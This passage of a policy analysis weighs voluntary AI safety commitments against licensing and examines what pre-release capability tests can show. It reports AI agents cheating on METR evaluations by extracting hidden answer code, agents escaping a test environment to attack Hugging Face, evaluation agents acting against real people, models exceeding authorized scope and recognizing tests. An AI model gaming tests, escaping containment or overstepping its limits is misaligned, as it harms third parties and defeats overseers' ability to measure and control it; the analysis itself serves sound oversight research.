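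NIST credits the agreements with "driving voluntary product improvements" but gives no examples. OpenAI described some in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025). CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which uses a computer on the customer's behalf, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. This is good evidence that developers act on findings when the fix is quick, but it doesn't show what they would do if testers recommended a delay of several months. No developer appears to have said publicly that it canceled a launch because of a result from CAISI or the UK AISI.

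Early test results can also help people outside the company. About a week after Anthropic announced the first Mythos model in April 2026, the UK government's *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (2026) cited UK AISI's tests and warned business leaders to prepare for stronger cyberattacks. Ministers could issue this warning without any power over the model's release.

Testers have no such influence over harms the developer is willing to tolerate. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that the Labour politician Anneliese Dodds told the House of Commons the institute's work had not prevented xAI's Grok from producing more than 3 million sexualized images. The minister replied that many of the images were already illegal. In that case, a testing agreement therefore did less than ordinary law could, though the institute focuses on other dangers.

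### How well companies kept the 2023 promises

Researchers have studied one set of commitments in detail. In July 2023, seven companies made eight commitments to the Biden White House, including testing by inside and outside experts, sharing information about risks, and protecting unreleased model weights. Eight more companies joined that September. Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024, when the White House called the commitments "cornerstones of responsible AI innovation" in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

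In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a program to detect insider threats. Two of the researchers separately scored all 16 companies on every question, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6 percent, and the whole group settled the rest.

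The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, averaged 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for the other companies. The companies closest to the frontier thus had the best records.

The differences between commitments were even larger:

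- **Labeling AI-made images and sound.** The average was 92 percent, but many companies passed automatically because they made neither. The eight that did averaged 84 percent.
- **Rewarding outsiders who report flaws.** The average was 34 percent, and eight companies scored zero.
- **Protecting model weights.** The average was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero.

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that the company had broken its promise. Only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting, and companies have good reason not to publish security details that could help thieves. Some of the companies that scored low on weight security also hardly developed models of their own. The 17 percent figure probably understates how well companies protected their models, but it is an accurate measure of how little the public could check.

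Other scores were generous. All 16 companies got credit for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the American testing institute. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for giving the government nonpublic information, and they earned it through their testing agreements. Wang and colleagues also rewarded constructive steps even when a company's other conduct worked against them. Meta, for instance, got a point for protecting children through its work with two nonprofits, although encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect.

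A high score doesn't prove that the promise changed anything, either. Every company reported what its models could do, but companies also do this to attract customers. To measure the effect of the commitments, researchers would need to know what the same companies would have done without them. The study ends before the models and incidents of 2026, and it leaves out xAI, which never signed.

### The Seoul commitments and company safety frameworks

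At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a more demanding commitment. Each agreed to publish a safety framework defining the point at which a severe risk became intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the model's risk below that point. The frameworks were due by the Paris summit of February 2025.

Some companies met their commitments late or only in part. xAI published a draft in time and promised a revision within three months, but did not publish it until August. In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro several weeks before publishing the document describing its safety tests. Critics called this a breach of the Seoul commitments. Google considered the release experimental, which shows that whether a company has kept a commitment can depend on how it defines a launch.

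The frameworks' content has also drawn criticism. Stelling, Murray and colleagues, in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), scored 12 of them on 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that copied the best practice from each of the other frameworks would have reached only 52 percent. Companies generally did not set numerical limits on risk or specify which model abilities would make them pause development.

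These scores measure the quality of the plans, not whether companies followed them, and some developers have since rewritten theirs. A vague framework is also easier to keep than a precise one. A company that promises only to weigh the risks carefully can almost never be seen to break its promise, unlike one that names a test score at which it will stop. A ranking based only on kept promises would therefore favor companies that promised little.

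### Holding a model back, and dropping the promise to pause

Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026, although no law required it to. It gave up sales to the public, and it probably did not act out of fear of the executive order or the export controls, because both came later. Anthropic had other reasons to be careful. An attack carried out with the model could have brought lawsuits and damaged its reputation. It could also still offer the model to selected partners. Even so, the case is evidence that competition does not always push companies to release a finished model.

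OpenAI's decision in September to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to interpret. Reuters, citing a Wall Street Journal report, said the company did so because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. OpenAI gave up a launch planned for October. But by then its agents had attacked Hugging Face, European regulators were asking questions, and officials in Washington had shown that they could take a competitor's models offline. OpenAI may have acted out of caution, fear of the consequences or both.

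Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards for a more dangerous model. The version that took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has similarly allowed the company to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

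A serious argument for such clauses is that if the most careful developer stops alone, less careful ones take the lead and the dangerous ability reaches the public anyway. With open models only about four months behind, a solitary pause might achieve little. But a pledge to pause matters most when pausing is expensive, which is usually when competitors are close. If every developer makes its caution depend on its rivals, each can cite the others as a reason not to stop. A rule binding on all of them would remove that excuse, at least for the developers it could reach.

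Yet Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview less than two months after dropping the pledge. Companies may therefore be more or less cautious than their written policies suggest. Outsiders also can't calculate how often companies show restraint, because they hear when a company announces that it is withholding a model but seldom hear when managers overrule an internal warning.

### The White House accord of September 2026

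The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. It is apparently the same promise that Londoño welcomed as a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

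The accord has four layers of oversight. CNA (2026) reported the dates that the companies and the White House added on December 3.

| Layer | Promise in September | Date added in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models during training and use for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep them from hacking other systems | Announce a process by December 31, 2026, and have minimum standards in place by January 31, 2027 |
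| Internal team | Check that the controls work and fix any problems | Form the team by December 31, 2026 |
| Outside auditor | Independently assess whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by December 31, 2026 |
| Board committee | Oversee the work and receive reports from the teams and auditors | "Aim" to meet by January 31, 2027 |

None of these deadlines had arrived by early December. The dates are still an improvement on the 2023 commitments, which Wang and colleagues criticized as too vague to check. In January, for example, anyone will be able to ask whether a company has hired an auditor.

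It will be much harder to learn what the auditor found, because the accord's published wording does not require companies to release the results. Business Standard's *US AI accord* also notes that there is no common auditor or single testing method. Each company can choose its own auditor, and presumably pays for it, so an auditor that wants to keep the client has a reason to be lenient.

The auditor's task is also narrow. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the assessment covers whether controls "are operating as intended". If a company decided to record only a tenth of what its agents do during tests, an auditor could confirm that the recording works as intended even if it missed an agent's attack on another company. The minimum standards due in January could close such gaps, but only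 if they specify what the controls must achieve.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that this may raise antitrust concerns, because competitors normally can't agree on how to bring products to market. Plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development. A law requiring the same precautions would remove much of this risk, since each company would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with its rivals.

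The accord covers a different group of companies from the earlier promises.

| Company | Score on the 2023 commitments | Testing agreement announced by May 2026 | Signed the 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | 80% | Yes | Yes |
| Google | 77% | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | 73% | Yes | No |
| Amazon | 67% | No | No |
| Meta | 67% | No | Yes |
| Nvidia | 50% | No | Yes |
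| xAI | Did not sign | Yes | Yes |

Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google appear in every column. Meta has promised to hire an auditor but was not among the companies that agreed to let CAISI test their models. Microsoft agreed to the testing but has not promised to hire an auditor. The accord does not fill the gap in testing, because it contains no promise of early government access and no condition for releasing a model.

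### Enforcing a promise through consumer-protection law

A voluntary promise can have legal consequences if a company makes it publicly. The Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive practices in commerce. To win a case, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would have to show that a company's claim was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to their choices. It would not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

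The FTC's easiest case would be against a company that falsely announced it had hired an independent auditor. A claim to have "robust" controls would be much harder to challenge because people disagree about what robust means, which gives lawyers a reason to keep a company's promises vague. The FTC also has little basis for a case if a promise is secret, because customers can't have relied on the unpublished terms of a testing agreement or of the government's review framework.

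The FTC has used this power for years against companies that broke their privacy promises. Facebook settled one such case in 2012 by agreeing to an order governing its conduct. In 2019, seven years later, it agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated that order. A first offense usually leads to an order rather than a fine, and a 2021 Supreme Court decision made it harder for the FTC to recover customers' money. The threat of enforcement may make companies more truthful, but enforcement is too slow to stop a dangerous release.

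The FTC is also in an unusual position. Reuters reported on September 30 that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. A few days later, its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, became one of the four leaders of Trump's new AI task force, which works with the same companies. According to Crowell & Moring, the task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. Ferguson may learn more about the companies this way, but he may also find it awkward to sue over an accord that the president signed with them. State attorneys general can bring cases under their own consumer-protection laws without waiting for him.

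Consumer-protection law can punish a company for claiming to follow a policy that it ignores, but it generally can't stop the company from dropping the policy. Anthropic announced the change to its pledge in February, so customers who read the new version knew that the old promise no longer applied. Any signatory of the accord could withdraw in the same way, whereas a licensed company can't drop its license's conditions.

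## What tests before release can and cannot establish

License conditions protect the public only if the tests behind them can identify a dangerous model. Voluntary review also depends on tests, because officials need them to decide which developers to invite. The best public evidence on how well such tests work comes from cybersecurity, where UK AISI published a series of increasingly difficult evaluations in 2026.

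### A simulated attack in 32 steps

UK AISI tests models' hacking skill on cyber ranges, which are practice networks built to be attacked. One, The Last Ones, imitates a small company's network. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, from exploring it to taking full control. The institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete them.

UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. Anthropic then supplied a newer checkpoint (saved version) of the same model. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer checkpoint finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts, while OpenAI's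 GPT-5.5 finished in 3. The newer checkpoint also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, which no earlier model had completed.

Ten attempts are a small sample, so three successes are compatible with a true success rate of about 11 to 60 percent, and six with a rate of about 31 to 83 percent. A law requiring review of any model that finished the range at least half the time would have covered the later version of Mythos Preview but not the April version, although both had the same name. A threshold of one half might also be too lenient, because an attacker whose model succeeds 30 percent of the time has a 97 percent chance of at least one success in 10 independent attempts.

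That calculation holds only if failed attempts have no consequences. This was true on the range, which had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, but a real company might notice the first attempt and shut the attacker out. UK AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them.

UK AISI built a harder range, Zero Energy, to test models against stronger protections. The range had no deliberately planted route for the attacker. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports that both Astra models solved the range in every completed run and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

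| Range | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

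The testers had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that they spent five months designing, building and securing it, and that a model solved it the first time they used it. If an authority needs five months to build a test, its threshold may already be out of date on the day it takes effect.

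Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the main ways Zero Energy still differed from a real target. The network was small, nobody was watching for intruders, and the testers had turned off one of Windows' built-in protections for technical reasons. They had also switched off the models' safeguards. A setup error gave the models a better starting position than the testers intended, though Mathur notes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the models still had no login credentials.

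Other features of the test probably made the models look weaker than they are. A larger budget, better supporting software or a human helper could all have improved the results. According to Help Net Security, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre did not regard the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organization, but thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks by themselves.

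### Why biological risk is harder to test

A computer can check whether a model has broken into a practice network, and testers can reset the network and try again. A typical successful run on Zero Energy took GPT-6.2 Astra about 15 hours and cost $168. The test also closely resembles the harm, since an attacker would use the model on real software in much the same way.

Written biology questions are also easy to score, but they measure only knowledge. Experts scored 38 percent on UK AISI's biology questions and 48 percent on its chemistry questions. Models have since far surpassed the experts in biology, but the institute cautions that knowledge alone does not make a model as helpful in a laboratory as an experienced researcher.

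Testers need volunteers and a laboratory to measure that help. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* describes a test of whether non-experts could write workable instructions for recreating a virus. Those with an AI model were almost five times as likely to succeed as those with only the internet, and the institute checked the capability in a real laboratory. This is much better evidence than a model's score on test questions. But writing workable instructions is only one step toward a weapon, and no responsible tester would ask volunteers to carry out the remaining steps with a dangerous pathogen.

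Studies of biological risk that rely on volunteers are slow. Testers have to recruit and supervise the volunteers, whose skill affects the result, and the developer may have replaced the model by the time the study ends. A biological threshold would therefore rest on more guesswork than a cyber threshold. The NSA's classified benchmark avoids this problem by covering only hacking. China's test questions are also easy to score, but they test for prohibited content.

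### One model, very different scores

Even a test that a computer can score may give no clear answer. METR, a research nonprofit, measures a task's length by how long it would take a skilled person, and a model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its public release, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden code that gave away the expected answer. The time horizon estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated such attempts.

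| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Stealing the answer could count as a failure, because the model has not shown that it can do the task, or as a success, because getting around computer security may itself take considerable skill. Leaving out these attempts avoids the choice but removes data on several of the longest tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* puts the lowest estimate roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and the highest at nearly seven weeks of full-time work. If a law set the threshold at 40 hours, whether the model needed review would depend on the scoring rule.

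METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust. It still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models in software and research and could not fully automate AI research. It based this judgment on scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. The judgment may well be sound, but a regulator would find it harder to defend in court than a test score, particularly if the developer had supplied much of the evidence.

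Newer tests still have this problem. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that capabilities are getting harder to measure. UK AISI has the same difficulty with its shorter cyber tasks. By May, Mythos Preview completed the six longest of these every time, even though the institute limited how much text the model could process. Once several models get nearly everything right on a test, it can no longer show which is the most dangerous.

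Scores also depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to a test and manages its memory. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports an extreme example from a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules the player has to discover. GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7 percent with a standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model saves. It scored 99.9 percent with a harness that preserved its earlier reasoning and compressed long conversations. With the standard harness, the score also depended heavily on how much reasoning the testers allowed. At a low setting, Astra scored 17.5 percent with that harness and 98 percent with the other.

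Scores on a dangerous-capability test could depend on the harness, as they do on ARC-AGI-3, which does not itself measure danger. Astra would reach a 90 percent threshold with one harness and fall below it with the other. The standard harness is useful for comparing developers on equal terms. For safety, the higher score matters more, because an attacker will use whatever setup works best. Testers may not know of that setup when they review the model. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) showed how much GPT-5.6 Sol gained from similar changes, after the model had been released. A fixed threshold therefore needs to specify the harness and budget, and officials need to revise both when better methods appear.

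Some critics think benchmarks exaggerate what models can do. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam) argues that tests a computer can grade favor clear-cut tasks over the messier ones people do at work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) offers some support. Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. These results are a good reason not to treat a high score as proof that a model can replace a researcher. They are less reassuring about hacking, because the attacker's goal is often clear-cut and a model can be dangerous without being a reliable employee.

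### What a flag would mean

Suppose an authority tests 20 models, one of which is dangerous. Its test catches 90 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 percent of safe ones. On average, it will flag 0.9 dangerous models and 1.9 safe ones, so about one flag in three is correct. Although the test is fairly accurate, false alarms outnumber correct flags because 19 of the 20 models are safe.

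Over 10 such groups, the authority would test 200 models, 10 of them dangerous. It would correctly flag nine, miss one and wrongly flag 19 safe models. The consequences of these results depend on what the authority can do once it flags a model.

| Test result | Under a license | Under voluntary review |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm | The developer can't release a safe model until it persuades the authority | Officials may ask for early access, but the developer can release the model anyway |
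| Miss | The authority approves a dangerous model, and customers may trust it more as a result | The dangerous model reaches the public without a head start for defenders |
| Correct alarm | The authority can refuse the model or require safeguards | Defenders may get a head start, but the developer still decides on release |

If each false alarm delayed a license by four months, the 19 safe models would lose a combined 76 months. If each led to a 30-day voluntary review, they would lose about 19 months at most. But a license would also let the authority stop the nine dangerous models it caught, whereas a voluntary review would depend on their developers choosing to act. Whether the extra delay is worth it depends on how much harm those nine would do. If the danger were moderate and defenders could prepare quickly, voluntary review might be the better choice. If even one model could cause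 an irreversible catastrophe, 76 months of delay could be justified.

How often a flag is right depends on the proportion of dangerous models as well as on the test. If five of 20 models were dangerous, a test that flags 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones would flag an average of 4.5 dangerous models and 1.5 safe ones. Three in four flags would then be right. The case for acting on a flag could therefore become stronger if more models become dangerous as their capabilities improve, even if the test gets no better.

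A licensing authority would not know how often its tests miss a dangerous model. Aircraft engineers can study parts that have failed, but AI testers have no collection of models known to have caused catastrophes to try their tests on. They can estimate how often a cyber test misses a known skill, for instance by comparing it with a more thorough test, but they can't estimate how often it misses a danger that nobody has thought to look for.

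### Harm during testing

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their test environment during an evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. The harm came from OpenAI's own work on its models, not from a customer's request, so a rule that controls only when the public gets a model would not have prevented it.

METR had already found that GPT-5.6 Sol often exploited weaknesses in its test environment. This was a warning about the model's behavior, but METR had concentrated on its capabilities, as most thresholds would. The model's results on the Zero Energy range illustrate the same gap between measuring capabilities and judging behavior, because GPT-5.6 Sol would have been cleared under a threshold set at solving that range.

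OpenAI built an evaluation to see whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would exceed its authority. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorized target 48 percent of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the evaluation itself, in response to a past incident. A model that passes may still exceed its authority in a situation the evaluation doesn't cover.

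Government testers can cause harm too. In August, UK AISI disclosed that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken sustained action against real people. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that the agents used Anthropic and OpenAI models. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute had given the agents internet access so they would have the same tools as an attacker. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, then tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and reassessed how it designed its tests. By October 1, it could resume most of its work.

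The institute later ran Zero Energy without internet access. This is safer but less realistic, so testers may have to give up some accuracy to avoid causing the harm they are trying to measure. The more tests a law requires, the more it needs to regulate how developers and officials run them. A license to train could include such rules, but so could a security duty that required no license.

### How testers can reduce the errors

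Supporters of testing before release have several answers to these problems, including using more than one test. In the hypothetical example with 200 models, suppose the authority adds a second, independent test with the same error rates. If it acts only when both tests flag a model, false alarms fall from 19 to about two, but it misses about two dangerous models instead of one. If it acts when either test flags a model, it misses only one dangerous model in 100, but raises about 36 false alarms. The gains would be smaller in practice, because tests often share weaknesses. A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests than GPT-6 Astra.

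Several tests can still give a fuller picture than one. Irregular's outside assessment, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, compared the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on three sets of cyber tasks, and Astra did better on all three. On one set, Astra's success rate was 63 percent on easy challenges, compared with 14 percent for Sol, and 39 percent on hard ones, compared with 17 percent, but neither model solved any in the most difficult group. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 100 percent on another test, ExploitBench. A reader who saw only that score might conclude that Astra could break into anything, while results from the most difficult group alone would not show its improvement over Sol.

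A safety margin deals with uncertainty by requiring precautions before a test proves them necessary. In OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the Critical level if, for example, it can carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. In August, the company said it could not rule out this level for Astra, and it strengthened its protections before it had a definite answer. By September, according to OpenAI, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a test of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because Astra did not refuse the other 8.5 percent, a regulator needs to test the safeguards as well as the model's underlying ability.

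A safety margin in a test threshold does not last long when models improve quickly. In February, UK AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, an authority that set its threshold at half the level it considered dangerous would get less than five months' warning, and the institute's next results exceeded the trend.

Outside assessors can reduce the developer's influence over test results, but only if they are free to publish them. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. METR says this did not change its conclusions, but it warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, since OpenAI could have blocked conclusions that relied on private information. It also argues that a traditional test before release can't establish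 whether a model has learned to evade the company's monitoring, because assessors would need deep access to internal systems. According to thezvi's *AI #197*, OpenAI has since agreed to allow some form of embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working within the company. A law could go further by guaranteeing assessors' access and their right to publish.

Retesting after release would catch some of what the original tests missed. Officials could repeat a test when a developer updates a model or when somebody finds a better harness. If the result were worrying, the developer could add safeguards or withdraw the model, unless its weights were already public. An open model therefore needs a larger safety margin before release. The National Cyber Security Centre expects open models to match Astra's hacking skills during 2027. Defenders could still use tests of those models after release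 to learn what to prepare for.

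## The argument that voluntary review keeps the market flexible

Opponents of licensing argue that it would make the market slow and rigid even if every test were accurate. They say AI changes so quickly that fixed rules soon become outdated, and that waiting for a license keeps better tools from the public. Large companies can afford a license more easily than new companies can, so in their view licensing protects the companies already in the lead. They also argue that it binds only domestic developers, which lets Chinese developers catch up. Under a voluntary review, they say, officials see a model early and can change their procedure without a new law, and a developer that can't wait can release its model anyway.

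David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, is the best-known advocate of this view. Kahn (2026) quotes his warning that an AI agency would "create long queues" in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI,'* a reference to the state office that issues driver's licenses. Castro (2026), writing for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, makes a similar case in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*. The physicist Steven Koonin (2026), at the Hoover Institution, argues in *Regulating AI Development* that governments can shape the technology but not hold it back.

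These critics agree about what they oppose, but not about what should replace it.

| Critic | Main objection to approval before release | Preferred alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Sacks | Queues, and lost ground to China | Voluntary review of up to 30 days |
| Castro | Delay, and political decisions about technical questions | More money for CAISI and voluntary partnerships |
| Koonin | Tests can't keep up, and other countries won't stop | Mandatory records of tests and incidents, open to a government body |
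| Londoño | Capture, politics and legal uncertainty | A law limited to significant risks, with checks on officials |
| Hyperdimensional | A single model is the wrong thing to regulate | Audits of the largest developers by certified private bodies |

Only Sacks and Castro defend a mainly voluntary system. The others want Congress to write binding rules of some kind. The flexibility argument therefore applies to pre-clearance, but much less clearly to a duty to test and report.

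### Rules that go out of date

Dean Ball, who advised the Trump administration on AI and was about to join OpenAI, wrote in Hyperdimensional in June 2026 that a safety standard published the next day could be irrelevant by September. Developers may eventually update a model's weights every day, or give each user a different version, which would leave no fixed product to approve. He also thinks developers need large-scale use to learn what good safeguards look like. For example, Anthropic released Fable 5 with very restrictive safeguards and needed to see how customers used the model before it could safely relax them.

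Legislators cannot rely on forecasts to set a threshold for AI. Winter and Bullock note in *Radical Optionality* that forecasters underestimated the growth of solar power for more than a decade, although the industry kept growing at roughly 25 percent a year. If experts could miss such a steady trend, legislators are unlikely to choose a threshold that stays right for long.

The record of testing supports this claim. UK AISI took five months to build its hardest cyber range, and a model solved it the first time it was used. But the NSA's benchmark will go out of date just as fast as a licensing agency's would, and an outdated threshold misses the same models whether review is mandatory or voluntary. Under a voluntary scheme, these mistakes burden developers less, and officials may be able to correct them sooner.

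The White House completed its voluntary framework in two months. China's national standard took about 18 months to go from a draft to a rule in force, and its main requirements hardly changed during that time. This comparison of speed is rough, because the Chinese standard is detailed and public, while the American framework is seven pages long and only people involved in the process can read it.

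Flexibility also makes a rule easier to weaken. The Cato Institute praises the September accord because companies and the government can adapt it as the technology changes. They can loosen it as well as tighten it, just as Anthropic loosened its own commitments when it dropped its promise to pause.

To settle the matter, researchers would need to know how long authorities take to revise a threshold and how many dangerous models escape review in the meantime. Nobody can yet count those models, but researchers can observe how long revisions take. The EU will be a useful case because the Commission has a duty to update its compute threshold.

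### What a month of waiting costs

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a Capabilities Index. The best score on the index has risen by about 14 to 15 points a year since 2024. The number of index points lost to a wait is the annual gain multiplied by the number of days and divided by 365.

| Wait | At 14 points a year | At 15 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 13 days, as with GPT-5.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
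| 30 days | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 90 days | 3.5 | 3.7 |

A 30-day review would thus leave the public about 1.2 points behind, and a 90-day review about 3.6. These are upper estimates of the progress lost, because the developer keeps working while officials test. If it finishes a model every four months, a 30-day review means each model reaches the public a month late, but the next one is still finished on schedule. The delays don't add up, so after three years and nine models the public is still one month behind.

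Part of the review may also overlap with work the developer would have done anyway. If a company had planned three more weeks of testing, a 30-day review would add only nine days, or about 0.4 points. Sacks seems to accept this. In a post quoted in NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026), he called the cut from 90 days to 30 "a game changer" because developers could now comply without delaying releases. If so, a mandatory 30-day review need not delay releases much either, provided officials meet the deadline.

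A license to train would slow progress more. If the same developer had to wait a month for permission before each training run, with no other useful work to do, its four-month cycle would become five months. Progress would fall from about 14.5 points a year to 11.6, and the gap would widen by 2.9 points every year. In practice, the developer could do research while it waited, so the loss would be smaller, but it could still accumulate, unlike the loss from a delay to release.

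Each week of delay also costs developers money because, as Ball points out, they recover much of a model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up. The loss depends on whether competitors have to wait too. Suppose a model would sell for 12 months before a better one replaced it. If only its developer waits a month, the company loses about 8 percent of the model's sales, or more if the first months are the most profitable. If every competitor waits equally long, the replacement also arrives a month late, and the developer still gets its 12 months of sales. It receives all the money a month later, which reduces the money's value by about 0.8 percent at a 10 percent annual cost of capital. A published rule for everyone could therefore cost a developer much less than a request made to it alone.

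The index does not measure what users lose. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that any safety review should count the benefits it postpones, such as faster diagnosis and better-protected hospitals. That is right in principle, but 1.2 index points cannot be converted into a number of patients. GPT-5.6 was released to some organizations 13 days before everyone else, so a researcher could compare what the two groups achieved, but no such study seems to have appeared. Such a study would also have to count the software flaws that defenders fixed during the wait as a benefit of delay.

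The more serious danger is that a review overruns. Castro notes that safety reviews of new aircraft take five to nine years. No AI proposal calls for a review nearly that long, but the FDA's trouble with generic drugs shows that regulators may miss a deadline if missing it has no consequences. The number of models under review also matters. According to Sacks, officials agreed that the June order should cover only models that make a large jump in hacking ability, as Mythos did, and not updates such as the one from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8.

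That limit may be hard to apply. Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics says in *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) that models seem to get better at finding flaws gradually rather than in jumps. If he is right, officials who wait for a jump might review nothing or have to pick an arbitrary level of ability as the threshold. A test that a model either passes or fails can make steady progress look like a jump, because the score stays at zero until the model can complete the last step.

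### Who could afford a license

Compliance has large fixed costs, which weigh more on small companies. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) cites an estimate that European companies spend up to $35,000 a year complying with the AI Act, not counting certification. That is 7 percent of revenue for a company that earns $500,000 and 0.007 percent for one that earns $500 million. Stanford HAI warned in 2023 that licensing could consolidate the market for this reason and also impede safety research by people with few resources.

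Other estimates are shakier. AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US* calls such figures "notoriously unreliable". Its author asked chatbots how long a company would need in its first year to comply with a California rule on risk assessments. Two projected 400 to 580 hours, compared with the official estimate of 120. The gap is a reason to distrust official numbers, but the chatbots' figures are also guesses. Crenshaw, of the US Chamber of Commerce, reports that rules like Colorado's could lead to the loss of 92,000 jobs nationwide. Colorado's law concerns discrimination by automated systems, and the figure is extrapolated from a forecast made before the law was due to take effect. Neither estimate measures the cost of licensing a frontier model.

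Waiting is a bigger problem for a newcomer than paperwork, which is unlikely to be the main barrier for a frontier developer. Even $1 million of legal and testing work would be 1 percent of the cost of a $100 million training run. An established company can fund itself during a review by selling its older models, but a start-up that spends $50 million a month and has nothing else to sell would need another $150 million to cover a three-month wait.

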